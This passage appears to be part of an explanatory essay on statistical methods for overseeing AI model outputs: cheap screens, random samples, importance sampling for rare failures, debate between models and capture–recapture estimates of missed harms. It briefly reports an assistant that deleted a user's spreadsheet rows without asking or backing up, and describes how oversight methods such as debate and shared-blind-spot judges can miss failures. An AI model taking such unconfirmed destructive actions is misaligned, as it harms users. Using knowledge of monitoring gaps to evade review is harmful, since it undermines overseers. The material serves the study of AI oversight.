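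$$P(\text{worth examining}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The classifier costs almost nothing to run on each conversation, whereas a reasoning model is slower and more expensive but can analyze it in much more depth. Judging by the name, the two work in a loop in which the reasoning model labels a small sample, those labels train the classifier, and the classifier picks the next sample to label.

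This kind of loop should be good at finding more cases of a known failure, but like an audit, it can end up checking only for that failure. Adding some random conversations to every round would reduce that risk.

Users' reactions can point to failures that nobody has listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then work out whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking or making a backup, and the error was discovered only because the user complained.

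Doubling the odds is a small gain compared with that from a good screen. In the example with 100,000 records, it would raise the average number of failures the reviewer finds from 0.5 to about 1. The method doesn't require anyone to describe the failure in advance, but it depends on users being unhappy, and a person with chest pain may feel relieved and thank the assistant when it tells them to wait. Sheahan reports that the judges also found problems users seemed not to notice, but these were in conversations where the mood had already declined.

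Even well-chosen prompts can miss failures if a model answers them differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt in 1% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that ten runs will show none. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines which prompts with no observed failures to run again when the budget is fixed. It tests whether a few early runs, together with similarities among the prompts, can be used to rank them without estimating each prompt's failure rate separately.

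### What a clean random sample can show

The screen with a 90% catch rate leaves five harmful records among 98,955 that it didn't flag. Suppose the reviewer finds time to read another 1,000, chosen at random from those, and none is harmful. If a share $p$ of the unflagged records is harmful, the chance of a clean sample of $n$ records is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

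$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose a screen lets through about 100,000 records, five of them harmful, and a reviewer reads 1,000 of these at random and finds no harmful ones. By the statistical rule of three, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the records, or about 300, are harmful. The sample can't show that the true number is five. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the reviewer would have to read about 45,000 records.

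A random sample is much better at revealing a common failure that the screen can't recognize. Suppose another 500 records contain the dangerous advice about ambulance costs, and the screen flags none of them. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would include five of these on average, with less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Even a sample of 200 would have a 64% chance of including at least one.

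If the reviewer can read only 1,000 records, using 200 of those for a random sample leaves about a quarter of the flagged records unread, including about ten harmful ones. That loss is easier to justify if the screen misses some kinds of failure. The reviewer can't know whether it does, so the random share should be larger for a new model or a new use, and smaller after several samples have turned up nothing unfamiliar.

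The reviewer can combine both kinds of reading into one estimate, as long as every record had a known chance $\pi_i$ of selection:

$$\text{estimated total} = \sum_{\text{harmful records found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

If the reviewer reads all flagged records and a random 1,000 of the others, each harmful flagged record adds one to the estimated total, and each harmful unflagged record adds about 99. Finding 45 harmful records among the flagged and one in the random sample would give an estimate of 144. That estimate is very uncertain, because finding one harmful record in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 550 among all the unflagged records.

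Mixing the samples without these weights produces a meaningless rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on real conversations, needed messages that can be understood only with a memory of earlier ones. Its proportional sample of 1,169 usable messages contained 40 of them. The researchers found another 364 by searching 11,581 unused messages, but calculated rates only from the proportional sample.

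### Sampling before release, and very rare failures

Before release, a new model has no real conversations to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that most safety tests give little information about how often a failure will occur in use, because they cover too little, don't resemble real use and are easy for models to recognize as tests. OpenAI's alternative is to take conversations people have had with earlier models and let the new model write the next answer.

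In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models each write a new final answer to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. An AI judge then checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in 0.003% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 answers.

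About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use, which is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones when their rates span four orders of magnitude. The sample also revealed that GPT-5.1 had learned to use web search as a calculator. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger. A random sample represents only the collection it comes from, and WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so reading more of them won't show what an agent does with tools during a long task.

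A failure that occurs once in a million answers would need about three million samples for the same 95% chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* avoids this with importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution $q$ where harm is more common and corrects for the difference. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the real model gives answer $y$, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = E_{y\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

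Suppose a less cautious model gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give it. In 10,000 runs, the less cautious model gives about ten harmful answers. Counting each as a thousandth and dividing the total by 10,000 gives an estimated rate of about one in a million for the real model.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated the rates of rare harmful behaviors in Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a thirtieth of the runs that ordinary sampling would need. They used mixtures of the model and a version with less safety training. Such methods help measure rare failures that a judge can recognize, but they work badly if the mixture hardly ever gives the harmful answers that the real model gives.

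### Chosen and random inspections in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment on factory pollution, run with an environmental regulator in India, that added random inspections to the ones the regulator chose. According to J-PAL, a research organization that runs field trials of public policies, each plant in the treatment group was due one guaranteed inspection in the year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each of the next three quarters, for an average of about three a year. The program more than doubled the number of inspections compared with the control group, and the regulator could not choose which plants in the treatment group got the extra ones.

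Despite the extra visits, the plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting and built a model of how the regulator normally works. They found that the regulator concentrates heavily on suspected polluters. Half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations with the model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

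The threefold figure therefore comes from a simulation, and no group of plants in the experiment received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. The figure also doesn't apply to AI records, because it measures how much plants cleaned up in response to inspections, and reading an old conversation doesn't change what the model did in it. But an experienced person can often choose what to check far better than chance, and that does apply to AI records.

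The same study gives a reason not to leave everything to that person's judgment. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants pollute, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator that wrongly believes a plant is clean may not visit for a year, so it doesn't discover the mistake. Anthropic's review of old tests had a similar weakness if, as reported, it left the category with the false police tip until last because the risk seemed low. A few random inspections may do little to reduce pollution directly, but they can correct the beliefs that guide the regulator's other inspections.

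### Letting an opponent choose the point to check

A judge who doesn't know where to look can rely on an opposing model to point out what matters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both models see the same question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information as the winner.

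In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has now narrowed to one point, which the judge can settle without comparing the beaches, weather and prices.

A mathematical example shows how much this selection can help. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million. If she gave the judge a list with one mistake, testing a random entry would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. In a debate, Alice also has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they repeat this until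 only one number is left after 20 rounds. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that last number is prime.

This works only if Bob can find the false half. If he can't count primes and has to guess, and Alice hides her error in one half each time, his chance of following the error through all 20 rounds is one in $2^{20}$, no better than testing an entry at random. The whole proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in a given setting.

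Irving and colleagues also compare debate with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which covers problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly.

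In earlier debate protocols, the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. This makes the premise easier to meet, though the honest debater still has to do its part correctly.

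In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a program that saw only a few of the image's pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed. Irving and colleagues stress that debate needs this kind of evidence, because two agents can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody can see how the coin landed.

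A debater who argues in words can also sway the judge through style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates in which the style of argument could vary while the evidence and conclusions stayed fixed, and concluded that cognitive biases undermine debate as a method.

For the chest-pain assistant, a second model could pick out the sentence in each answer that is most likely to cause harm, and a physician would check only that sentence. This could save a lot of reading. But if both models classify a dangerous symptom as harmless, the second will not pick out the error. Leading models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so the physician should also read some complete answers chosen at random.

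### Estimating what the checks missed

The rule of three gave a limit of about 300 missed records when the true number was five. An overseer can get a tighter estimate by planting faults, which means adding known harmful records to the stream and counting how many the checks find. Suppose a team secretly adds 200 harmful records to the 100,000, and the screen flags 180 of them. Its catch rate appears to be 90%. If the reviewer has confirmed 45 real harmful records among those it flagged, the estimated total is

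$$\frac{45}{180/200} = 50,$$

so about five remain. Allowing for chance in the 200 planted records, the number is probably between three and eight.

That precision depends on the planted records being as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to write obvious examples, such as an answer that bluntly tells someone with crushing chest pain to go to bed. If the screen catches 90% of those but only 45% of the subtler real ones, it has found 45 of 100 real harmful records and missed 55. Lightly edited real failures work better as planted records than invented ones, but they still resemble failures somebody has already found. In AuditBench, the method of implanting a hidden behavior strongly affected how easily the investigator found it.

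Capture–recapture doesn't require planted faults. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. In place of two catches, two reviewers can independently read the same 1,045 flagged records. Suppose reviewer A finds $n_A = 36$ harmful records, reviewer B finds $n_B = 30$, and $m = 24$ are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 36, or two thirds. If B also finds two thirds of all harmful records, the total is

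$$N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{36 \times 30}{24} = 45.$$

The two lists together contain 42 different records, so about three remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a record that A found than any other record. In practice, some failures are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose that 15 of the 45 records are so subtle that both reviewers overlook them, and that the reviewers find the same shares as before of the other 30. A then finds 24, B finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The estimate is 30, and since the lists contain 28 different records, the reviewers believe they have missed two when they have missed 17. Two AI judges with similar blind spots would also make the estimate too low. If the reviewers specialize in different kinds of failure, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high instead.

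Pairing methods that fail for different reasons, such as an AI judge and user complaints, therefore helps. Someone must also confirm every find before counting it, because false alarms that appear on only one list inflate the total. Neither reviewer can find anything in records they never read, so the estimate of 45 covers only the flagged records and leaves out the five that the screen missed.

Planted faults and capture–recapture can both give a low estimate of the remaining failures even when the checks have missed a whole class of them. The random sample is less precise, but it doesn't assume that unknown failures resemble known ones. It can still miss failures that the reader doesn't recognize. If the three methods disagree, it is safer to act on the largest estimate until someone finds out why.

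### Revising the list

When a check finds a new failure, the overseer should add both that case and the general kind of situation to the coverage map. After the failure with ambulance costs, for example, the map should include other reasons people might avoid hospital. If developers retrain the model to fix the problem, they should keep some conversations out of the training data so they can use them in the next test.

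When the random sample turns up a failure, the overseer also needs to find out why the other checks missed it. If no check covered the situation, the list of checks had a gap. If the screen passed the record, the overseer can retrain the screen or lower its threshold for similar records. If a reviewer had already read a similar record and seen nothing wrong, reading more records the same way won't help, and the reviewer needs better instructions or more expertise.

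The overseer can drop checks that no longer affect any decision, but should keep checks for rare and fatal errors and occasionally test them with a planted failure.
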